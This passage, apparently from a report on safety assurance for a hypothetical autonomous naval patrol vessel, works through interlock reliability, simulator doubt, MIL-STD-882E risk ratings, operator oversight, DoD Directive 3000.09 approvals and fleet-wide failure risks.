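The probability that the vessel ever fires outside the area is at most 1 percent, because it has one interlock for life. There is a 99 percent chance that the interlock is perfect and blocks all of the roughly 100 requests, and a 1 percent chance that it is imperfect and may let one or more through. The calculation that gives 63 percent, which would rule the vessel out, is wrong because it treats every contact as if the vessel had a new interlock with its own 1 percent chance of being imperfect.

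Littlewood and Rushby bound the probability of failure on a single demand and the rate of failure over time, but they do not calculate the chance that a system will run for its whole lifetime without failing. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, lists assessing lifetime freedom from failure as one use of a probability of imperfection.

Both calculations allow an average of one wrong shot per vessel, but in the correct one the shots are concentrated in the unlikely case that the interlock is faulty, when there could be up to 100 of them. Ten vessels with the same interlock would either all have the fault or all be free of it, so the bound for the whole fleet is also 1 percent. Halving the planner's requests to 50 leaves the lifetime bound at 1 percent, because a faulty interlock might let the first one through. Lowering the bound substantially requires better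 evidence about the interlock or a planner that will probably never make such a request.

The 1 percent has to cover specification errors as well as coding errors and mistakes in the proof. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection by the safety property that the component should have had, so an interlock is imperfect if its specification omits the requirement for a recent position fix, even when the code meets that specification.

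Faults that come and go, such as a broken relay or a position error that no check could have caught, need a separate figure because the risk from them accumulates with use. If the vessel fires 100 shots in its life, and such an error makes one shot in 10,000 land outside the area, this adds about another 1 percentage point to the chance that at least one shot will do so.

A monitor can also cause harm when it works as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays as they tried to recover. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a monitored quantity and the real danger as a matter of reliability, because the match varies from one occasion to the next.

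They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 percent and 0.01 percent credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed component, but concede that nobody has experience assessing them. Some of the same researchers later relaxed the idea of perfection. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a "quasi-perfect" component, which may fail, but so rarely that the difference from a perfect one has no practical importance. For the patrol vessel, 1 percent is ten times the commander's limit of one in a thousand for all failures together.

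### Doubt about the simulator

The collision figure needs a different calculation. Importance sampling gave a rate of one collision in a million missions, which over 500 missions is a probability of 0.0005. This would meet the commander's limit if the simulator were right. Suppose the assessors see a 5 percent chance that it is badly wrong, and that the lifetime probability of a collision would then be 0.1 (again invented figures). The overall probability is

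0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000475 + 0.005 ≈ 0.0055.

The total is 11 times the simulated figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from doubt about the simulator. If the testers ran many more simulations and the vessel never collided, the total would still be 0.005.

Littlewood and Rushby use the same form of sum for causes that could make both of their components fail at once. They add that some UK assessors reject any claimed failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, because some doubt about the system's basic requirements will always remain.

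Sea trials without a collision do little to reduce this doubt. Even if the simulator is wrong, the vessel has almost a 99 percent chance of completing 60 missions without one. By Bayes' rule, such a record lowers the probability that the simulator is wrong from 5 percent to only about 4.9 percent.

Comparing the simulator's results directly with measurements at sea, as in the radar trials in heavy waves, can reduce doubt about the simulator much more. Suppose a set of comparisons would expose a wrong simulator nine times out of ten and would never reject a good one. If the simulator passes, the probability that it is wrong falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the lifetime probability of a collision falls from 0.0055 to about 0.001. A programme with money for either more simulated missions or more measurements at sea should choose the measurements.

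The probability that the vessel either collides or fires a shot that a faulty interlock should have blocked is at most the sum of the two figures, about 1.6 percent, whether or not the causes are linked. Reporting this as the vessel's overall risk would be misleading because it leaves out the risk to civilian boats inside the area, which are the most likely victims and for which the assurance case has no acceptable figure.

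### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case goes out of date when the vessel changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the updating for a hypothetical robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a second. One tool checks the logic of these rules, and the model checker PRISM calculates probabilities, such as the robot's chance of entering a forbidden zone.

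Each time an engineer saves the file of properties for PRISM to check, the team's software runs PRISM and rebuilds that part of the assurance case. It creates a sub-claim for each property and attaches the formula and the result. Engineers still have to link the results from the other tool by hand. The team has built only the part that works during design, but it plans to add monitors that would reopen a claim if the claim's assumptions failed in service.

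For the patrol vessel, links of this kind would show which parts of the argument a change affects. Retraining the classifier would require reassessing the sub-claim about civilian boats, but not the proof of the interlock. Automatic updating also prevents copying errors and stale figures. It does not check whether the model resembles the real machine or whether anyone has chosen the right properties, so a wrong probability in the model will carry through to the argument.

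### Confirmation bias

People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, the British armed forces' term for this kind of argument. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. They missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

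Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because this makes them look for what they would otherwise overlook. In their method, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt about a case, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim.

Bias can affect any method of assessment, not only assurance cases, because a team that wants a vessel to pass can also choose easy tests or leave hazards off a list. An assurance case at least gives outsiders a written argument to challenge, but this helps only if they have the time, data and authority to do so. Engineers who write the objections to their own case will tend to choose ones they can answer, so the navy should have a separate team with access to the raw results write them instead. It could test that team by planting a few known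 flaws in the case and counting how many the team finds.

### The dispute over numbers for confidence

Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an entire assurance case deserves. These include Bayesian networks, which update linked probabilities as evidence arrives, and scores based on how many of the listed doubts engineers have removed. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to give each claim a confidence score and reopen any claim whose score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95.

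The overall confidence in a safety case can depend more on the rule for combining scores than on the evidence. Suppose a case rests on 20 sub-claims, each with 95 percent confidence. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36 percent, whereas averaging the scores gives 95 percent. Averaging can also hide a fatal weakness, since nine sub-claims at 99 percent and one at 10 percent average about 90 percent.

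Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in 2017. They found little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the methods could give implausible ones. Bloomfield and colleagues also regard calculating confidence as a research topic. They expect that engineers will often work on each doubt until they judge it insignificant, then describe their confidence simply as "adequate".

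Supporters of using numbers can point to deliberately cautious rules. Littlewood and Rushby report one, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that the planner asks for a shot outside the area on no more than one contact in 100, and 90 percent confident that the interlock's probability of imperfection is no more than 1 percent. The doubts add up to 15 percent, so she can be at least 85 percent confident that the probability of a wrong shot is no more than one in 10,000 per contact. This holds even if the two doubts are linked. However, with 20 sub-claims each held with 95 percent confidence, the doubts add up to 100 percent and the rule supports no confidence.

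The critics are right that a case's score of 0.95 should not be grounds for approving a weapon, but rough numbers help show which doubt matters most. Nobody can measure the 5 percent doubt about the simulator, but at any value from 1 to 20 percent, it adds more to the collision risk than the simulated rate does. A reviewer who thinks 5 percent is too low can try 20 percent and see the lifetime probability of a collision rise to about 0.02, which she could not do if the simulator were simply rated "adequate".

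## From evidence to a decision on naval employment

The patrol vessel's safety reviewers report its residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards, but they do not decide whether it may sail. A named official must accept that risk before the Navy exposes anyone to it. The level of risk determines how senior that official must be. Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts grade each unwanted event by severity and probability, then use a matrix to find its risk level.

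### The risk matrix

An event belongs in a severity category if its worst credible result meets any one of that category's criteria. The table leaves out the criteria for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
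| 3. Marginal | Injury that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

The probability levels describe how often the event should occur in the life of one item, here one vessel. An optional appendix adds example limits in numbers. An earlier edition, 882C, had the same limits, as slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, show. A later set of NDIA slides reproduces the current matrix:

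| Probability in the life of one item | Example limits | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: likely to occur often | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: will occur several times | 0.01 to 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: likely to occur sometime | 0.001 to 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
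| D. Remote: unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable: so unlikely that one may assume it will not occur | Below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. A programme cannot reach it with warnings, procedures or training.

In the earlier calculations, the chance that a faulty interlock ever lets a shot land outside the declared area is at most 1 percent, the boundary between Probable and Occasional. The collision probability of 0.0055 is Occasional. Either event could kill someone, so both risks are High. The risk of a fatal event drops to Serious only when its lifetime probability is below one in a thousand, which is also the commander's limit for all failures combined. It drops to Medium below one in a million and is never Low.

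These ratings depend on the numbers, which do not fit the words very well. An event with a lifetime probability of 1 percent will not "occur several times" in the life of one vessel. Most people would call it unlikely but possible, which is the wording for Remote, and the risk would then be only Serious. Another set of NDIA slides says analysts should rely on the words when they have no quantitative data on frequency. The 1 percent is a judgement about the interlock, not a measured frequency, so a programme manager could argue for the lower rating in good faith. Reviewers should settle on numerical limits before they have any results. The U.S. Air Force (2014) let its programme offices add numbers that suited the system and agreed with the standard's words, but did not let them change the definitions of severity.

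Reviewers also need to insist that the probability be measured over a whole service life. Dividing the 1 percent by 500 missions gives 0.00002 per mission, which looks Remote. Dividing it by 10,000 contacts gives one in a million per contact, which is on the edge of Improbable. The rating would then fall from High to nearly Medium without any change to the vessel.

Even a careful risk rating doesn't show how much the analysts know. Two risks can fall in the same cell even if one rating is based on years of records and the other on a guess. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose judging the strength of the analysts' background knowledge alongside likelihood and severity, by asking whether relevant data exist, whether the assumptions are valid and whether experts agree. They designed their framework for international regulation,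 but a navy could use the idea by adding a column to its hazard list. For the patrol vessel's collision risk, the navy would note there that most of the 0.0055 comes from doubt about the simulator.

### Credit for the operator

The risk of firing on a civilian boat inside the declared area depends largely on the operator. Suppose the planner calls for fire whenever the classifier labels a boat hostile, and 100 civilian boats get that label over the vessel's life. If the operator stops 99 percent of the resulting calls, the expected number of wrongful engagements is

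100 × 0.01 = 1.

The chance of at least one is about 63 percent, so the event is Frequent and the risk is High. If three hostile labels in a row were required, about 81 false calls would still reach her, and the chance would only fall to 56 percent. To bring the chance below one in a thousand on her own, she would have to miss fewer than one in 100,000 false calls.

Even 99 percent is a generous assumption. By the rule of three, testers would need to see the operator catch about 300 false calls without a miss to support it. In the earlier model of the radio link, she had a 20 percent chance of overriding in any one second, so the vessel would also have to hold its fire for 21 seconds to give her a 99 percent chance, provided that the link worked throughout. An operator who had lost track of events during a quiet watch would need longer.

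The calculation also assumes that the operator is as good at catching the classifier's mistakes as she is at judging boats in general. She may not be, because the same cue can mislead both of them. Suppose 20 of the 100 falsely labelled boats carry a long pole that looks like a gun barrel in haze. The operator misses half of these and 1 percent of the other 80. The expected number of wrongful engagements is then

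80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.8.

A test that showed the operator randomly chosen civilian boats could miss this problem, since few of them would have poles. Testers should measure how often she fails to catch the classifier's mistakes. The best way is to save the classifier's actual errors and mix them into her exercises without warning. If she does badly, a larger image from the same camera will not help much. She needs information from a different source, such as a thermal camera or a radio call to the boat.

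US officials have accepted part of this argument. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement. The delegation added that automation can carry out human judgement. That is true of the declared area, which a commander chooses in advance and the interlock enforces. It is less convincing for target labels, because the classifier can mislabel boats in ways no commander chose.

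The operator's role may also shrink. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. The patrol vessel would then proceed unless the operator objected, so a missed message would have the same effect as approval.

### Who signs

The department's acquisition instructions determine who can accept a risk under MIL-STD-882E, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. The programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept Serious risks, and the service's senior acquisition executive can accept High risks. A representative of the future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Some titles are changing. For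 example, the Army is creating a "portfolio acquisition executive" for autonomy, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The senior acquisition executive would decide on all three of the patrol vessel's main risks. The main virtue of this arrangement is that it makes a senior person answerable for the worst risks, but that person's organisation has spent years buying the vessel. The user representative speaks for the sailors, but the trawler's crew has no representative. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many affected groups to decide how much risk is tolerable, though they admit it is hard to say who would belong to it internationally.

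The Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board independently reviews each programme's hazard analyses and test results at several stages of development, and a specialist panel examines the software. The Navy set up the board after a rocket fired by accident on the flight deck of the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 sailors. NOSSA, the Navy's ordnance safety office, chairs it. The board can agree that a programme may proceed, list problems that the programme must fix first, or withhold agreement. A High risk needs both the board's technical review and the signature of the acquisition official, who formally accepts the risk.

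After a navy accepts a vessel, a commander must still decide whether to use it on a particular day. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that Navy commanders could ask about a learned model. Is the environment within the range of the training data? If not, does another argument account for the difference, or could someone collect more data first? Did the developers work with enough rigor for the mission? These are the right questions, but a commander at sea cannot answer them alone. Before the vessel leaves port, the reviewers would have to turn the answers into limits that the commander can check, such as wave height, visibility and the types of boat in the training data.

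### Directive 3000.09 and the test manuals

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds a separate set of approvals. Developers must design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. They must verify and validate the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator.

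Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons that defend against objects such as incoming missiles. The patrol vessel searches for contacts and can fire on boats with people aboard, so it should not qualify for this exemption. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

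The 2023 revision added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to help programmes through them, but no major new limits on development, as Breaking Defense reported at the time. Human Rights Watch called the result an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. For a safety reviewer, the larger problem is that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or "realistic" numerically. A programme could meet every requirement in the directive whether its classifier's false-alarm rate was 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

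According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 text of the directive also listed jamming, decoys and false signals among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, and it classed excessive harm to bystanders as an unintended engagement. A team that rated only accidental malfunctions would therefore leave out part of what the directive requires.

As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive still seems to be in force. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that on 5 June the president ordered an update within 90 days, so the deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new version. The White House also ordered yearly reviews of the directive after the update. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems,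 which will be published only after a further review. The rules are likely to change before a programme that starts now is finished.

The department's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires testers to assess the whole system with its operators in realistic conditions, including hostile action. They must also keep testing as the software changes. Tests on stored recordings alone are therefore not enough to approve the patrol vessel's classifier.

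There may not be enough people left to apply these rules. In September, the Pentagon's independent test office still had fewer than half the authorised civilian posts it had before the cuts of May 2025. The division that teaches programmes about the department's principles for responsible AI is smaller still. KJZZ reports that it received authority for ten posts in 2023, had filled three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. In the same audit, four of the ten officials surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not match those principles. The sample is small, but it shows that a programme can proceed with requirements that do not match the principles.

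The independence of the testers is also in question. The National Law Review describes a joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, and a Senate committee's proposal for a robotics command with its own operational test authority. People who use a weapon know things about it that outside testers do not. But a command with a deadline for fielding drones has a reason to judge them ready, so the navy should give the raw test results to somebody outside the command.

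### The Royal Navy's duty holders

In the Royal Navy, senior officers called duty holders accept risks to life, and more serious risks require a more senior duty holder. The British armed forces adopted this structure after the inquiry into the 2006 Nimrod fire. Duty holders must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them further unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Even a small risk can therefore be unacceptable if a cheap fix exists. The American standard also directs programmes to reduce risk as far as cost, time and performance allow, but in practice a risk's rating largely determines how much attention it gets.

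Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that British practice divides the evidence in two. Equipment authorities show that a machine is safe to operate, using a safety case and a certificate from the Naval Authority, and training authorities show that people can operate it safely. Similarly, a car needs a roadworthiness test and its driver needs a licence. The commanding officer is responsible for the machine and its operators together, and can accept minor risks. In an emergency he may break the rules on his own authority if he can justify it, but he remains accountable whatever the risk to life.

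A learned component such as the contact classifier falls between the two, because it is equipment but does a lookout's job. The authorities that train lookouts have no way to examine training data, so Spayne and colleagues propose that data specialists make a third judgement, that a system is "safe to operate itself safely". They expect some systems will never pass. They also suggest treating autonomy as an adjustable setting, so that a ship could cross empty water by itself and return to human control near traffic.

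The proposal correctly identifies a role that nobody fills, but it does not supply a test for the classifier. Its model was still hypothetical when Spayne and colleagues published it, and they were still conducting interviews to check it. A more basic problem is that most of the 20 defence and industry staff they had already interviewed confused automated equipment, which follows fixed rules, with autonomous equipment. A duty holder who makes that mistake may accept a learned system on evidence suited only to equipment that follows fixed rules.

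### The possible decisions

The official authorised to accept a risk can also send the vessel back or approve only part of what the programme requested. The table uses invented effects to illustrate how several decisions would change the expected number of wrongful engagements, starting from the 100 false calls and the operator who stops 99 percent of them.

| Decision | What changes | Expected wrongful engagements | Main weakness |
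|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Nothing | 1 | The risk is High |
| Restrict the area | The vessel stays in waters with a tenth of the civilian traffic | 0.1 | Traffic moves, and the threat may be elsewhere |
| Add a monitor | The gun stays locked if a boat's transponder identifies it as civilian; half of civilian boats have one | 0.5 | Attackers can fake a signal |
| Require training | The operator stops 99.5 percent of false calls | 0.5 | Skill fades between exercises |
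| Restrict the mode | The gun stays locked until the operator selects a target | Depends on the operator's own errors | The vessel cannot fire when an enemy jams the link |
| Refuse | The vessel does not sail | None from this vessel | A crewed boat may have to take the same risks |

MIL-STD-882E ranks safeguards by type. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, then add warnings. Procedures and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. The ranking is sound, but programme managers are often tempted to start with procedures and training because a training course costs less than a new gun lock.

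If the official imposed the limits on area, the transponder check and the training together, and their effects multiplied, the expected number would be

100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.025.

This is 40 times better than before, but the risk is still High. It would be better to restrict the mode for this vessel. The vessel could patrol and avoid collisions by itself in calm water, but its gun would stay locked until the operator selected a target from evidence she could judge independently. The Navy would lose the ability to fire during jamming, and it would still have to assess the operator's mistakes and any electrical fault in the lock. The British certificate for the uncrewed APAC24 boat was a similarly cautious approval.

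### Retraining and updates

An acceptance covers the vessel as the reviewers examined it. If the system is changed after operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires further verification and testing to check that critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets, the environment or the expected enemy countermeasures can also require a new senior review. It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. Retraining a classifier usually is, even if its score improves, while correcting a spelling on the operator's screen is not.

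Suppose the old classifier labelled 100 civilian boats hostile and the retrained one labels 60. If the old version labelled 40 of those 60 correctly, the developers have removed 80 mistakes and introduced 40. The operator may have learned over the years that the old version mislabels crab boats. She has no such experience with the new one, so her 99 percent needs testing again too.

A navy that retrains its classifier every month can't hold a full review each time. It could agree in advance on the kinds of change it will allow and the tests each must pass, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices that use AI. The tests might set a maximum false-alarm rate for every important group of boats and require that performance not worsen for any group. A version that failed, or a change outside the agreed kinds, would go back to the official who accepted the original risk.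 The plan works only if developers cannot see the test boats, since monthly attempts at the same test would eventually produce a classifier tuned to those boats rather than to boats in general.

### When the probability changes

The matrix combines a severity with a probability but has no place for a date, so it is open to Berzins's objection that the probability changes when a war starts. The remedy for a change that nobody controls is fairly simple. Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate, the rate at which the unwanted event occurs at time *t* if it has not yet happened. The probability that it occurs by time *T* is

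*P* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

Suppose the patrol vessel's collision rate is one in a million missions in peacetime, as simulated, but one in 1,000 in war, when boats flee and the enemy jams radars. If all 500 missions take place in peacetime, the probability of a collision is 0.0005, and the risk is Serious. If 50 of them take place in war, the probability is about 0.049, and the risk is High. An analyst who puts the chance of such a war at one in ten would take a weighted average of the two probabilities, which is about 0.0054, and the risk would still be High.

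The average is useful for deciding whether to buy the vessel, but it is a poor guide for a commander, who will know whether a war has started. The Navy could give her separate ratings for peacetime and wartime, and let the peacetime acceptance lapse when hostilities begin, so that an official would have to sign a new one. Somebody would still have to estimate the wartime rate. The official would also have to be available at the start of a war, when time is short, so the second decision should be drafted in advance.

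An enemy who adapts is harder to represent with a rate, because his choice depends on the Navy's. Game theory analyzes both choices together. Suppose the patrol vessel can fire on its own or wait for the operator, and attackers can come openly or hide among fishing boats. The table gives invented figures for the expected deaths per attack, counting both sailors and fishermen.

| | Open attack | Attack from among fishing boats |
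|---|---|---|
| Vessel fires by itself | 1 | 9 |
| Vessel waits for the operator | 4 | 3 |

If attackers have hidden in one attack out of ten, a conventional analysis favours letting the vessel fire on its own, with 1.8 expected deaths against 3.9 for waiting. But once the enemy notices that the vessel fires on its own, he will hide every time, and expected deaths rise to 9. If the vessel waits, the worst he can cause is 4. The cautious choice is therefore to wait, despite what past frequencies suggest. Choosing at random, with the vessel firing on its own one time in nine, would lower the worst case to about 3.7, but few commanders would want to defend a random choice to a dead fisherman's family.

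The answer depends on the four numbers and on the assumption that the enemy wants as many deaths as possible. An enemy who cares about the fishermen, or who does not know which mode the vessel is in, might choose differently. In 2021, Berzins listed time-dependent and game-theoretic risk as research questions. Neither idea is new, and the US Coast Guard began using game theory to schedule patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. The Navy lacks an agreed way to include the results of such analyses in a safety rating. Until it has one, reviewers can report the worst case among the enemy's plausible choices alongside the average.

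### Delay and fleet-wide failure

The Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027 and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. CSIS is not quite consistent about Russia's progress, since it credits Russia with fielding fully autonomous systems but also judges that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Its argument about learning doesn't depend on how far Russia has got, and it proposes to gain the experience in US exercises, where safety reviewers would also want it gained.

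Defense Secretary Hegseth has already made the risk of delay part of policy for one kind of weapon, defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September 2026 memo. Under it, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials should give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not authorise compromises to public safety, according to the department's release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued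 the memo in November as a corrected copy.

The memo does not cover the patrol vessel, but the Navy might want similar rules for it. Counting the harm caused by delay is reasonable. If two people a year die on crewed patrols in the strait, and the vessel would prevent those deaths, a six-month review would mean one more death. Interim approval with the gun locked would prevent some of those deaths while testing continued. The rule on refusals is more worrying because it may make approval the easier choice for a tired reviewer. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, but the published descriptions include no such duty for an official who approves one.

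One reason not to rush deployment is a risk that grows with the number of vessels. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long people take to correct it. If a person must approve each attack, a fault can do only limited harm before somebody notices. An autonomous weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same flaw may do so at the same time.

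In an invented example, a software update makes the gun on each of ten patrol vessels start firing when the vessel's clock passes a certain date. Each gun fires a burst every ten seconds, and an operator needs a minute to recognise the fault and stop one vessel. A single vessel would therefore fire six bursts. If one operator had to stop all ten vessels in turn, they would fire 330 bursts in total (6 × (1 + 2 + … + 10)). If one command could stop the whole fleet at once, they would fire 60. All three outcomes have the same severity in the risk matrix, because a single death already counts as catastrophic.

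Suppose each of the ten vessels had a different interlock, and each design had an independent 1 percent chance of a fault. Compared with a shared design carrying the same risk, the chance that all ten were faulty would fall from 1 percent to nearly zero, but the chance that at least one was faulty would rise from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. A navy that most fears a mass failure might accept this, but it would have to pay for ten safety analyses and would probably do each one less well.

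Scharre assumed that the weapons work properly under most conditions, and he acknowledged that people also kill civilians and their own side by mistake. His argument therefore mainly concerns how many patrol vessels to field at once, and it does not rule out fielding them. The Navy could still learn quickly by sending out two vessels first, with limited ammunition and a separate operator for each, and installing every update on those two before the other eight. It would gain experience sooner than if it waited for a finished fleet. A fault that depended on the date would still affect all ten at once if the Navy had updated the other eight by then, so engineers would also need to run each new version on a test bench with its clock set forward.
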